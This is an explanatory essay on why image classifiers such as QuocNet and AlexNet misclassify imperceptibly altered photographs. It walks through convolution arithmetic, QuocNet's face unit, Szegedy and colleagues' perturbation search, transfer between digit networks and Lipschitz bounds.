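# Why QuocNet and AlexNet classify near-identical images differently, and why the difference is hard to explain

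## How a vision network labels an image, and what would count as explaining it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "car" or "ostrich". Since about 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts millions of constants in the arithmetic until most of the labels are correct, so no programmer writes rules for what a car looks like. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. AlexNet, a neural network, then labeled the altered photographs "ostrich", and a classifier built on another network, QuocNet, stopped recognizing cars. When magnified, the alterations look like noise and don't show why the labels changed.

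To ask why the label changed, we need to know the arithmetic that turns an image into a label and agree on what would count as an answer.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a color photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the brightness of red, green and blue. A picture 248 pixels wide and 400 tall is stored as 297,600 numbers. Each is usually between 0 and 255, and researchers often rescale them to between 0 and 1. The network's entire input is the list of these numbers in a fixed order, called *x*.

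The smallest part of the network is the unit, also called a neuron. A unit has one weight for each number it receives. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias) and, in the commonest design, replaces a negative result with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, *a*, is the unit's activation for that image.

Many image networks, AlexNet among them, arrange this arithmetic as a convolution: they apply one small grid of weights at every position in the picture. Suppose every row of a gray picture reads 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, so that the left half is dark and the right half bright. Suppose the grid is three by three, with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, and that the bias is −0.4. As the grid slides across three rows of the picture, it gives these results:

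| Pixel columns under the grid | Values in each row | Weighted sum | With the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

The activation is above zero only where the picture changes from dark to bright. On a mirror image of the picture, the weighted sum at the boundary is −2.4, which the cut-off changes to 0. So this grid of weights detects vertical edges, but only those with the dark side on the left. Because every position shares the same grid, a five-by-five grid needs only 25 weights however large the picture is, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 gray picture needs 10,000.

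A layer applies many such grids side by side, each with its own weights. The next layer does the same kind of arithmetic on the resulting activations. The cut-off at zero makes stacking layers worthwhile, because without it any number of them would reduce to a single weighted sum. Scientific American describes the usual result as a progression from the raw image to increasingly abstract features, ending in a layer of perhaps 1,000 units, one for each category. The activations of this last layer, which skips the cut-off, are the class scores.

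A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "ostrich" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network labels the image "car".

Training starts from random weights. For each example, the computer compares the network's probabilities with the correct label and computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.41 if the picture does show a car, and it would fall toward 0 as the probability of "car" approached 1. The computer then uses calculus to find how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many labeled pictures. AlexNet has around 60 million weights,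 and nobody chose any of them individually or wrote down what it is for.

The same calculus applies to the input pixels. Stanford's course notes, *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as "a single differentiable score function" from raw pixels to class scores, so one can hold the weights fixed and calculate how fast a score would change as each pixel value changes. Together, these rates are the gradient with respect to the pixels. For the edge unit over columns 2 to 4, the activation changes at a rate of +1 for each pixel on the right, −1 for each on the left and 0 for each in the middle. Brightening the right column by 0.01 and darkening the left by 0.01 raises the activation from 2.0 to 2.06. Over columns 1 to 3, where the cut-off has set the activation to 0, all nine rates are 0.

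For a whole network and the photograph above, the gradient has 297,600 entries. It describes only small changes, because a larger change pushes some units across their cut-offs, which changes the rates.

### Activation space and adversarial examples

The activations of one layer also form a list, which Szegedy and colleagues write as φ(x). If the layer has 4,096 units, the list has 4,096 numbers, which give each image a position in a 4,096-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

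A direction in the space is a weighted combination of the layer's units. Suppose a layer of three units has activations 2.0, 0 and 0.5 for some image. The direction with weights 1, 0 and −2 then has the value 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 for that image. A single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. A researcher who inspects units one at a time assumes that the network's features correspond to single units, but nothing in the training procedure ensures this.

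A perturbation *r* is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. Adding it to an image *x* gives x + r. The size of *r* is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem of finding the smallest *r* that makes the network give x + r a chosen wrong label *l*, while every pixel value stays within the permitted range. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. The term now covers any image altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the network misclassifies it while people still see the original class.

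"Deliberately chosen" is essential to the definition, because random changes of the same size have far less effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". On pictures of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images from near-perfect to zero with perturbations averaging 0.065 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. Random noise more than four times as large made the same network misclassify 4.3% of the images.

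### Three things "why" can ask for

Someone who asks why AlexNet called a picture an ostrich may want to know which pixels mattered, which internal features changed between the original picture and the altered one, or how the weights turned the pixels into features and those features into a high score for "ostrich". Researchers have studied these questions somewhat separately. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* names two main threads in the field: attribution, which assigns the answer to parts of the input, and feature visualization, which makes pictures of what units react to.

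For the edge unit, all three answers are short. The pixels that matter are the left and right columns under the grid. The feature is a vertical edge with its dark side on the left. The computation adds up the right column, subtracts the left column and 0.4, and replaces a negative result with zero.

Even here, the answers lead to different predictions. When the grid covers a patch whose rows have the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.6 and the activation is 0.2. Someone who knew the computation would have predicted this, but someone who knew only the name "edge detector" would probably have guessed 0, because few people would call such a gentle brightening an edge.

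One way to test an explanation is to check whether it predicts cases that nobody used in finding it. The other is to change the thing it names as the cause and watch the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include both tests in their definition of a valid explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists the four conditions the definition requires: an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions, and trace a step-by-step causal chain rather than a mere correlation.

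Predicting a network's labels is too weak a test of an explanation, because the feature that causes a label can occur alongside others. If every ostrich in a photo collection stands on dry grass, "it responds to ostriches" and "it responds to dry grass" predict the same labels for the whole collection. Researchers have to remove the grass or the bird to find out which explanation is right. The network's accuracy doesn't settle this either, since an explanation of a highly accurate classifier can be entirely wrong. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement between the network's behavior and reality, from faithfulness, which researchers test by intervening.

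The right intervention depends on the question. To test a claim that certain pixels matter to a label, an experimenter can cover those pixels and compare the drop in the label's score with the drop from covering an equal number of other pixels. But the score may also fall because covered images are unusual inputs. An adversarial pair allows a cleaner experiment, in which the experimenter restores the original values of only those pixels in the altered image and checks whether the original label returns.

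To test a claim about features, the experimenter runs the altered image through the network and, at the layer in question, replaces the value along the named direction with its value for the original image. The later layers then compute as usual. If the original label returns, the change along that direction was needed for the error. On new images, the value along that direction should also be higher when the supposed property is present than when it is absent.

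*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more demanding test for claims about the computation, called a completeness test. It keeps the internal variables that the explanation mentions and replaces all the others with baseline values, such as their values on other images. If the behavior persists, the explanation is approximately complete for that behavior. The result depends on the choice of baseline. An explanation that passes may still include redundant parts, and one trimmed to the minimum may lack parts that matter on rare inputs.

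### A true explanation can be too long to use

*From Approximation to Emergence* sets three requirements for an explanation. It should be faithful, simple enough for a researcher to inspect (legibility), and useful beyond the examples it came from (coverage). The problem with adversarial examples is easiest to see when an explanation meets some of these requirements but not others.

A network can confidently label a picture of apparent noise "baseball". One can build such a picture by following the gradient, which means checking whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker raises the baseball score and changing it accordingly. The label therefore seems to have an explanation. Each pixel contributes a little to the baseball score, the contributions add up, and a computer could print the full list of them.

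The objection is that this list is about as complex as the procedure it is meant to explain. It is shorter, with 297,600 entries for the photograph above against AlexNet's 60 million weights, but it covers only one picture. If the hue shifts a little, the entries may all be different, and the only general way to produce the new list is to run the network again. By contrast, a person who calls something a baseball can point to a roughly round white area with curved rows of stitches across it. This is a compressed explanation, in which a few parts stand in for an enormous number of pixel values and remain the same when the ball is nearer, dimmer or seen from the other side.

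One reasonable objection is that the pixel changes may draw a baseball too faintly for people to pick out of the noise, much as a noise-reduction program can recover a picture that the eye cannot. The compressed explanation would then exist, and human eyesight would be the obstacle. But a network able to read such a faint ball would have to be remarkably robust, and it is more likely that the procedure has found and exploited a weakness. Reasoning alone can't settle the question, but the two explanations imply different things about what a second network could learn from the perturbations, and researchers can test that.

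The comparison also assumes that the human explanation is faithful, which is uncertain. People say "white, round, stitched" when asked, but they can't observe the computation in their own visual system. Their answer is legible and has good coverage, but it could have both qualities without being faithful.

### Unlabeled parameters

A blunter view is that any model with many millions of unlabeled parameters is inscrutable for that reason alone, so there is no need to look at particular pictures. If an image network with 100 million weights were replaced by an equivalent program of five million lines of ordinary code, in which a million variables had nonsense names, the program might be somewhat easier to follow, but nobody could read it either.

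A diagram might show that the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, that either of these wets the sidewalk, and that a wet sidewalk is slippery. Replacing the five variable names with random strings would not change any calculation, but a reader could no longer tell what the diagram is about.

If missing labels are the problem, study might supply them. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn takes roughly this position in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that the numbers seem inscrutable only because we don't yet understand them. An astronomer in 1600 could have called Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions inscrutable, but Kepler later derived his laws from them. On this account, networks are hard to understand mostly because the visible world is complicated, and any system that captured as much of it would be about as complicated. Researchers have already found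 some recognizable parts in image networks, such as detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces.

The historical analogy shows that large tables of numbers can have a short explanation, but not that these tables do, because the planets happened to obey simple laws and the contents of photographs may not. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* also concedes that researchers had not reverse-engineered the vast majority of weights in larger models. A label that a researcher attaches to a unit after the fact needs the same testing as any other explanation. For example, "edge detector" was a fair name for the small grid of weights above, but it led to the wrong prediction for a gentle ramp of gray.

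## QuocNet: a face detector learned without labels, and the cars it stopped recognizing

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), a team from Google and Stanford University, trained a network on unlabeled pictures to find out whether a unit selective for faces could arise anyway, as a baby might learn to group faces together simply from seeing many of them. Their paper, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, calls one of the network's units a "face detector". The network had about a billion weights, compared with nine in the edge detector. Szegedy and colleagues later called the network QuocNet, after the first author, Quoc Le.

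The training images were 200-by-200-pixel color frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

### Filtering, pooling and normalization

QuocNet is a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from an internal description of it, so the pictures take the place of labels. (Researchers now often use "sparse autoencoder" for a tool that analyzes another network, but here it is the image network itself.) QuocNet has nine layers, made up of the same three-layer stage repeated three times.

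The first layer of each stage consists of filters. In the first stage, each filter unit receives a patch of 18 by 18 pixels in all three colors, or 972 numbers, and computes a weighted sum of them. It does not set negative sums to zero.

In the second layer, each pooling unit squares the outputs of a five-by-five neighborhood of filter units, adds the squares and takes the square root. If only two of the filters respond, with outputs of 3 and 4, the result is 5. It is still 5 if the two outputs trade places, or if the 3 becomes −3. Pooling therefore preserves how strongly a group of filters responds but not which ones responded, so a small shift in the picture makes less difference to the result.

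The third layer normalizes contrast. Each unit subtracts a weighted average of the activations around it, then divides by a measure of how much those activations vary. If every activation in the neighborhood doubles, the difference and the divisor both double and the output stays the same, so high-contrast and low-contrast versions of a photograph give similar results. A faint pattern on a plain background can also produce as large an output as a bold one, although the layer limits this effect by keeping the divisor at 0.01 or above.

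Only the filter layers learn. For a stage with input *x*, training minimizes the following quantity, summed over all the examples:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + 0.1 · Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ holds the weights of the filters, and W₂ holds the weights that turn the filters' outputs back into an estimate of the input. The first term is the squared error of that estimate. In the second term, Hⱼ is the fixed weights of pooling unit *j*, and ε is a small constant. Apart from ε, this term adds up the pooled activations. Filter outputs of 3 and 4 add 5 to the sum if they belong to the same pool, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different pools. Training tries to keep this sum small, so it tends to put filters that respond to the same pictures into the same pool, and to leave most pools nearly inactive for any one picture, which is what "sparse" means. Le and colleagues trained all three stages together on the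 sum of their objectives, without labels such as "face", "cat" or "car".

QuocNet has separate weights at each position, so it isn't a convolutional network, although people often call it one. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), which describes a close copy of the network, draws the same distinction. The separate weights are one reason the network is so large. They also allow the filters in the top left corner to detect different patterns from those in the bottom right. If a unit near the top of the network responds to a face in several positions, that tolerance comes from pooling and training. Le and colleagues considered separate weights an advantage, because the network can then also learn tolerance to changes other than shifts.

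### How good the face unit was

After training, Le and colleagues went through the units one at a time with 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, called everything above the threshold a face, and kept the best score. They ran several comparisons in the same way:

| Detector | Accuracy on faces |
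|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in a one-layer network | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best unit in a network without contrast normalization | 78.5% |
| Best unit in QuocNet | 81.7% |

The researchers chose the best unit and its threshold using the same images they scored it on, which inflates the result. But the best unit they found in an untrained network by the same method reached only 67.0%, so luck in the search can't account for much of the gap.

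In the most informative comparison, Le and colleagues ran a standard face-detection program over the training pictures, removed every picture in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit then did slightly worse than a simple template at detecting faces. This is good evidence that the original unit became selective for faces because there were faces in the videos. Removing the pictures is the kind of intervention an explanation needs, although it changes the training data rather than the network's internal values.

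Still, the name "face detector" fits the unit only roughly. At 81.7% accuracy, its activation was on the wrong side of the threshold for about 6,800 of the 37,000 images, or almost one in five. Answering "no face" every time gets 13,026 wrong, so the unit removed slightly less than half of those errors.

Other units were weaker. On test sets with the same proportion of positive images, the best unit for human bodies reached 76.7% and the best for cat faces 74.8%, compared with 67% to 68% for the best templates. The cat unit still became the famous one. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) announced on Google's blog that one artificial neuron had "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats".

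Coates and colleagues' copy of QuocNet, with 1.8 billion weights, had a more selective face unit than the original, at 88.2%. Its best body unit reached 80.2% and its best cat unit 73.0%. They expected a network with 11 billion weights to do better, but its best face, body and cat units were less selective, at 86.5%, 74.5% and 69.4%. Substantial tuning and added nonlinearities improved these numbers only slightly, and Coates and colleagues thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms or methods of analysis.

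Pictures also made QuocNet look understandable. Le and colleagues showed the 48 test images that activated the face unit most strongly, along with a picture made by feature visualization. To make it, they held the network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels to raise the unit's activation as far as possible. They kept the sum of the squared pixel values at 1 so that they couldn't raise the activation just by making all the values larger. Even *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) grants that the result "definitely looks like a face". Le and colleagues took the pictures as confirmation that the unit "indeed learns the concept of faces".

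Both kinds of picture come from the top of the unit's range. The threshold that gave the 81.7% accuracy is much lower, and the unit's errors are faces that fall below it and other images that rise above it. A synthesized face shows one thing that activates the unit strongly, but not what else can push it past the threshold. It also leaves open whether a single unit is the right part of a network to inspect, a question Szegedy and colleagues took up with AlexNet.

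Finally, Le and colleagues tested whether the unit tolerated changes in a face's position, size and angle. They shifted and resized ten face images and plotted the unit's average response. For rotation, they used ten sequences of photographs in which a person's head turns. The slides for their conference talk show shifts of up to 20 pixels, a tenth of the picture's width, sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and head turns of up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the unit was robust to all three kinds of change. That is a reasonable summary of the average, but ten faces are a small sample, and an average can stay high while the response to one face collapses.

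### The cars

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained a classifier to answer "car" or "not car" from the activations of the network's last layer, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Le and colleagues had instead adjusted the whole network on labeled pictures for their own object-recognition tests. Szegedy and colleagues then started with photographs of cars that the classifier recognized and used an optimization procedure to find a small perturbation for each. The classifier no longer recognized the cars in the altered photographs, although a person would still see the same cars.

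Their figure shows each original beside its altered version and a difference image. The difference image magnifies the absolute value of each pixel's change, so a rise from 120 to 123 looks the same as a fall from 120 to 117.

That loss matters, because whether a pixel became lighter or darker can decide what a unit does. At the boundary between dark and bright, the edge detector from the previous section has an activation of 2.0. Three perturbations, each changing the same six pixels under its grid by 0.01, affect it differently:

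| Left column | Right column | Activation | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 darker | 0.01 lighter | 2.06 | 0.01 in both columns |
| 0.01 lighter | 0.01 darker | 1.94 | 0.01 in both columns |
| 0.01 lighter | 0.01 lighter | 2.00 | 0.01 in both columns |

All three would produce the same difference image. So the magnified pictures for QuocNet may look like meaningless speckle partly because the figure leaves out the signs. Restoring the signs might not make the pattern readable, but nobody can judge that from the absolute values.

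Szegedy and colleagues also don't give the magnification factor for this network, so readers can't convert the brightness of the difference image back into a size. They leave out the average size of the perturbations and the number of cars they tried, though they give all three figures for AlexNet. They also don't report how accurate the car classifier was on ordinary photographs.

Without the classifier's accuracy, we can't tell how much QuocNet's activations changed. A binary classifier stops recognizing a car once the car's score falls below a threshold. A tiny change in the activations would have been enough if the classifier was poor and the cars started just above the threshold, but the activations must have changed a lot if the classifier was good and the cars started far above it. They must have changed at least somewhat in either case, since they are the classifier's only input.

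Even with these gaps, the case adds to the AlexNet result because QuocNet learned its features without labels, and a classifier built on them failed in the same way. AlexNet learned from labeled pictures, which might encourage a network to rely on any pattern that happens to predict the labels. The QuocNet result weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the classifier itself learned from labels.

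### Average tolerance and the worst case

A network can tolerate a 20-pixel shift and still fail on a change too small to see because the two tests sample very different sets of images. Shifting a photograph to the right by up to 20 pixels produces 20 new images. A 200-by-200 color picture has 120,000 values, and if each may rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3 to the power of 120,000 possible images. Tests on a handful of shifts, sizes and angles give very little evidence of how the network will classify all of these, and optimization can find the ones it gets wrong without trying them one by one.

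The contrast is easier to measure in DINOv2, a recent network that also learned its features without labels. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on top of it. The smallest version of DINOv2 classified 94.9% of ordinary photographs correctly. Accuracy stayed above 94% when the photographs were mirrored, blurred, compressed or stripped of color, and fell to 82.6% when they were rotated. It fell to zero when an optimizer changed each pixel value by at most 3 levels out of 255.

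Belousov and colleagues also measured how far the network's activations moved, which Szegedy and colleagues left unknown. DINOv2 summarizes each image as a list of activations. They compared the lists for the original and altered images using a score that is 1 when two lists point in the same direction in activation space and 0 when they are perpendicular. Blurring left the score at 0.88, but the optimized perturbations lowered it to 0.2. At least in DINOv2, the features themselves changed drastically, so the classifier on top was not the only weak part.

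Ordinary distortions can also reduce accuracy. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), simulated frost reduced DINOv2's accuracy on photographs of food by 3.3%, and an effect like looking through textured glass reduced the accuracy of another network, CLIP, on a general collection by 9.4%. Both losses are small compared with a fall to zero.

Other networks that learned without labels share DINOv2's weakness. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven networks that had learned features without labels with one that had learned from labels. Averaged over several kinds of attack, the seven lost between 46% and 57% of their original accuracy, and the labeled one lost 55%. Some of the methods without labels helped a little, but none came close to solving the problem. This supports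 the view that the QuocNet result is more than a quirk of one network or one car classifier.

Ordinary shifts and rotations, like those in Le's test, can make a network fail, just as strange, speckled perturbations can. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tried 775 combinations of shift and rotation on each image to find the worst one. The shifts were up to about a tenth of the picture, and the rotations were up to 30 degrees in the picture plane. Under the worst combination, accuracy fell from 76% to 31% on a standard collection of photographs and from 93% to 3% on a collection of tiny images. Random shifts and rotations from the same range reduced accuracy much less. A network can therefore tolerate a kind of change on average, yet still fail on most photographs under some particular change of that kind. The curves for QuocNet's face unit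 were averaged over ten faces, so they could not have revealed such failures.

Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change how a network represents it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the frame of a photograph by one pixel, as a tiny turn of the camera would, and checked which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class was closest to it in DINOv2's activation space. For about 38% of the photographs, some one-pixel shift changed which picture was closest. This is a strict test, because two of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally close. The label changed for fewer than 7% of the photographs, so the labels alone would not have revealed most of the changes in activation space.

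## AlexNet: photographs relabeled as ostriches

AlexNet won the 2012 contest that made neural networks the standard tool for classifying images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it to choose among 1,000 labels, using 1.2 million labeled photographs from ImageNet, a collection of pictures from the web.

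The network has eight layers with weights, five convolutional followed by three fully connected. Each unit in a fully connected layer receives every activation from the layer below. The input is a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 grids of weights, each 11 by 11 pixels, across the picture in steps of four pixels. Max pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers and keeps only the largest activation in each three-by-three window. The windows are two positions apart, so they overlap. The convolutional part ends with 9,216 activations, which feed 4,096 units, then another 4,096, then the 1,000 class scores. The connections from the 9,216 activations to the first 4,096 units account for about 38 million of the network's 60 million weights.

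In the contest, a program could offer five labels for each picture, and its answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The winning entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single AlexNet, which is closer to what Szegedy and colleagues tested, had an error rate of 18.2%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on shifted and mirrored versions of each photograph, and varied the lighting by adding the same small amounts of red, green and blue to every pixel. These lighting changes cover only three of the 150,528 directions in which a picture can change. Szegedy and colleagues called such alterations statistically inefficient because they are so similar to one another, and searched directly for changes that cause misclassification.

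### Searching for the smallest change

Their problem, in symbols, was to

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

where *f* gives the network's label for an image and *l* is the label they wanted, such as "ostrich". An optimizer can't solve this by following a gradient. As the pixels change, the label stays at "car" and then jumps to something else, and until it jumps there is no sign of progress. So they replaced the requirement about the label with a penalty:

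minimize c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel value still between 0 and 1

The loss is the same as in training, the negative logarithm of a label's probability, but it is computed for the wrong label. If AlexNet gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.0001, the loss is 9.2, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. The loss falls smoothly as the probability rises. The constant *c* sets how large the penalty is for changing the picture.

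For a given *c*, Szegedy and colleagues minimized the sum with L-BFGS, an optimization method that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing. They used a variant that keeps the pixel values in range. For the line search, they repeated the minimization with different values of *c*, checking the label each time.

A small example shows what the line search does. Suppose "car" leads "ostrich" by 2 points, these are the only two labels, and each unit of perturbation in the most effective direction closes the gap by 4 points. The scores are then equal at a perturbation of 0.5, and anything larger produces "ostrich". Minimizing the sum gives:

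| c | Size of the perturbation | Probability of "ostrich" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | car |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | ostrich |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | ostrich |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 0.98 | ostrich |

At a high price the optimizer stops too early, and at a low price it changes the picture more than necessary. The smallest successful perturbation comes from the largest *c* that still produces the label. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the minimum *c*, which, taken literally, would give the largest perturbation. They probably meant the smallest change.)

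In this example the method approaches the exact answer, 0.5, as *c* approaches 2. AlexNet's loss has many local minima, and L-BFGS can settle in one that isn't the lowest. The perturbations it finds produce the wrong label, but smaller ones may exist, so the published sizes are upper limits on the size needed.

### What the difference image contains

Szegedy and colleagues randomly chose photographs that AlexNet had labeled correctly and ran the search with "ostrich" as the target. AlexNet labeled every altered photograph in their figure "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They state that they did not pick out the successes afterwards, and that the search worked on every image they tried, for every network in the paper. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508.

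For their digit experiments, they define distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. If the AlexNet figure uses the same measure, the typical change is 0.006508 × 255, or about 1.7 gray levels out of 255. To make this visible, they multiplied each change by 10, added 128 so that an unchanged value appears as middle gray, and cut off anything below 0 or above 255:

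| Change in gray levels | 128 + 10 × change | Value shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 |
| 1.7 lighter | 145 | 145 |
| 1.7 darker | 111 | 111 |
| 12 lighter | 248 | 248 |
| 13 lighter | 258 | 255 |
| 20 lighter | 328 | 255 |

Changes beyond about 12.7 levels all look alike, but at most 1.7% of the values can have changed by more than that. A larger share would make the average squared change too high to match the typical change of 1.7 levels.

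Unlike the QuocNet pictures, this one preserves the sign of each change. A reader with the full-resolution file could subtract 128, divide by 10 and recover nearly the whole perturbation, including the size and direction of the change in each pixel's colors. So missing pixel information can't be the reason AlexNet's difference images explain so little.

The difference images contain no information about the network. Anyone can compute one from the two photographs without knowing which network the perturbation fools. For example, the perturbation that raised the edge detector's activation from 2.0 to 2.06 has no effect on a second unit with the same weights but opposite signs, whose activation at that boundary stays at 0. The difference image is the same in both cases. To find out which features led AlexNet to relabel a bus or a dog as an ostrich, an experimenter would have to run both photographs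 through the network and compare the activations. The figure doesn't include those activations. Szegedy and colleagues examined AlexNet's units in the same paper, but with ordinary photographs.

### Random noise and other networks

The ostrich figure has no comparison with random noise, so it doesn't show whether any speckle would have fooled AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues did make that comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. Besides the milder noise mentioned earlier, they tried noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People can hardly read the resulting digits, yet the accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations designed to cause errors brought it to zero at a size of only about 0.06.

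Geometry explains much of this gap. A digit has 784 pixel values, so a perturbation averaging 0.065 per value has a total length of 0.065 × √784, or about 1.8, and the search puts all of that length into one effective direction. Random noise spreads over all 784 directions, and its small changes mostly cancel along any one of them, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 typically moves the picture by only 0.3 in a given direction. AlexNet's inputs have 150,528 values, so noise is spread much more thinly, with a square root of 388 instead of 28.

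Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made for one network caused errors in others. Their abstract presents this transfer as a property of deep networks in general, but all their measurements of it come from small, non-convolutional networks trained on MNIST. For AlexNet, they report only "first qualitative experiments", which they thought also suggested transfer.

Perturbations transferred unevenly between networks trained on the same digits. Those made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each caused errors on 20.3% of the digits in a similar network with layers of 100, but only 6.6% in the opposite direction. Perturbations made for one very simple classifier caused error rates of 47% and 48.1% in these two networks, but at 0.14 they were more than twice as large as the others, which must explain some of the higher error rates. A few of the high figures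 in the table don't reflect transfer. For example, the same simple classifier misclassified 22.7% of the examples made for a related classifier, but it already misclassified 21.2% of its training digits without any perturbation.

A second experiment is cleaner. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into halves and trained two networks of different sizes on one half. On the other half they trained a third network, with the same design as the first. They then made perturbations for the first network, using test digits that none of the three had seen. The percentages are error rates:

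| Change to the test digits | First network | Different size, same half of the data | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest successful perturbation (average 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations of the smallest successful size barely affected the network trained on the other half of the data, causing an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise. Enlarging the perturbations by about 60% (the paper's text gives 40%) raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

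The two rows are consistent because the search stops as soon as a digit crosses the first network's boundary between labels, and another network's boundary may be at a different distance. A somewhat longer step in the same direction moves many digits across the other network's boundary too. So the harmful directions are fairly similar across networks, but the distances needed to cause an error are less similar. Other pairings across the halves gave error rates between 22% and 50% at the larger size.

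The agreement between networks trained on different halves of the digits rules out that the perturbations exploit accidents of one training run. But both halves come from the same collection and were prepared in the same way, so the result doesn't show that networks trained on unrelated data would agree. Szegedy and colleagues did not explain the agreement. Researchers later looked for an explanation by training networks on the perturbations alone and by studying overlapping features.

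### How much eight layers can magnify a change

They did offer a partial explanation for why a tiny change could have a large effect in the first place. The weights of a layer limit how much a perturbation can grow as it passes through. If φ(x) is the layer's output, there is a number *L* such that, for every image and every perturbation,

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz bound. For a weighted sum, the smallest such number is the largest factor by which the weights stretch any direction, known as the largest singular value. Replacing negative results with zero never moves two outputs farther apart, so the cut-off adds nothing. If one layer can at most triple a perturbation and the next can at most double it, the two together can at most multiply it by six. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the subject, still derives the bound for a whole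 network by multiplying the layers in this way. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues calculated eight values, and the running product is easy to add:

| Layer | Largest possible stretch | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
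| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

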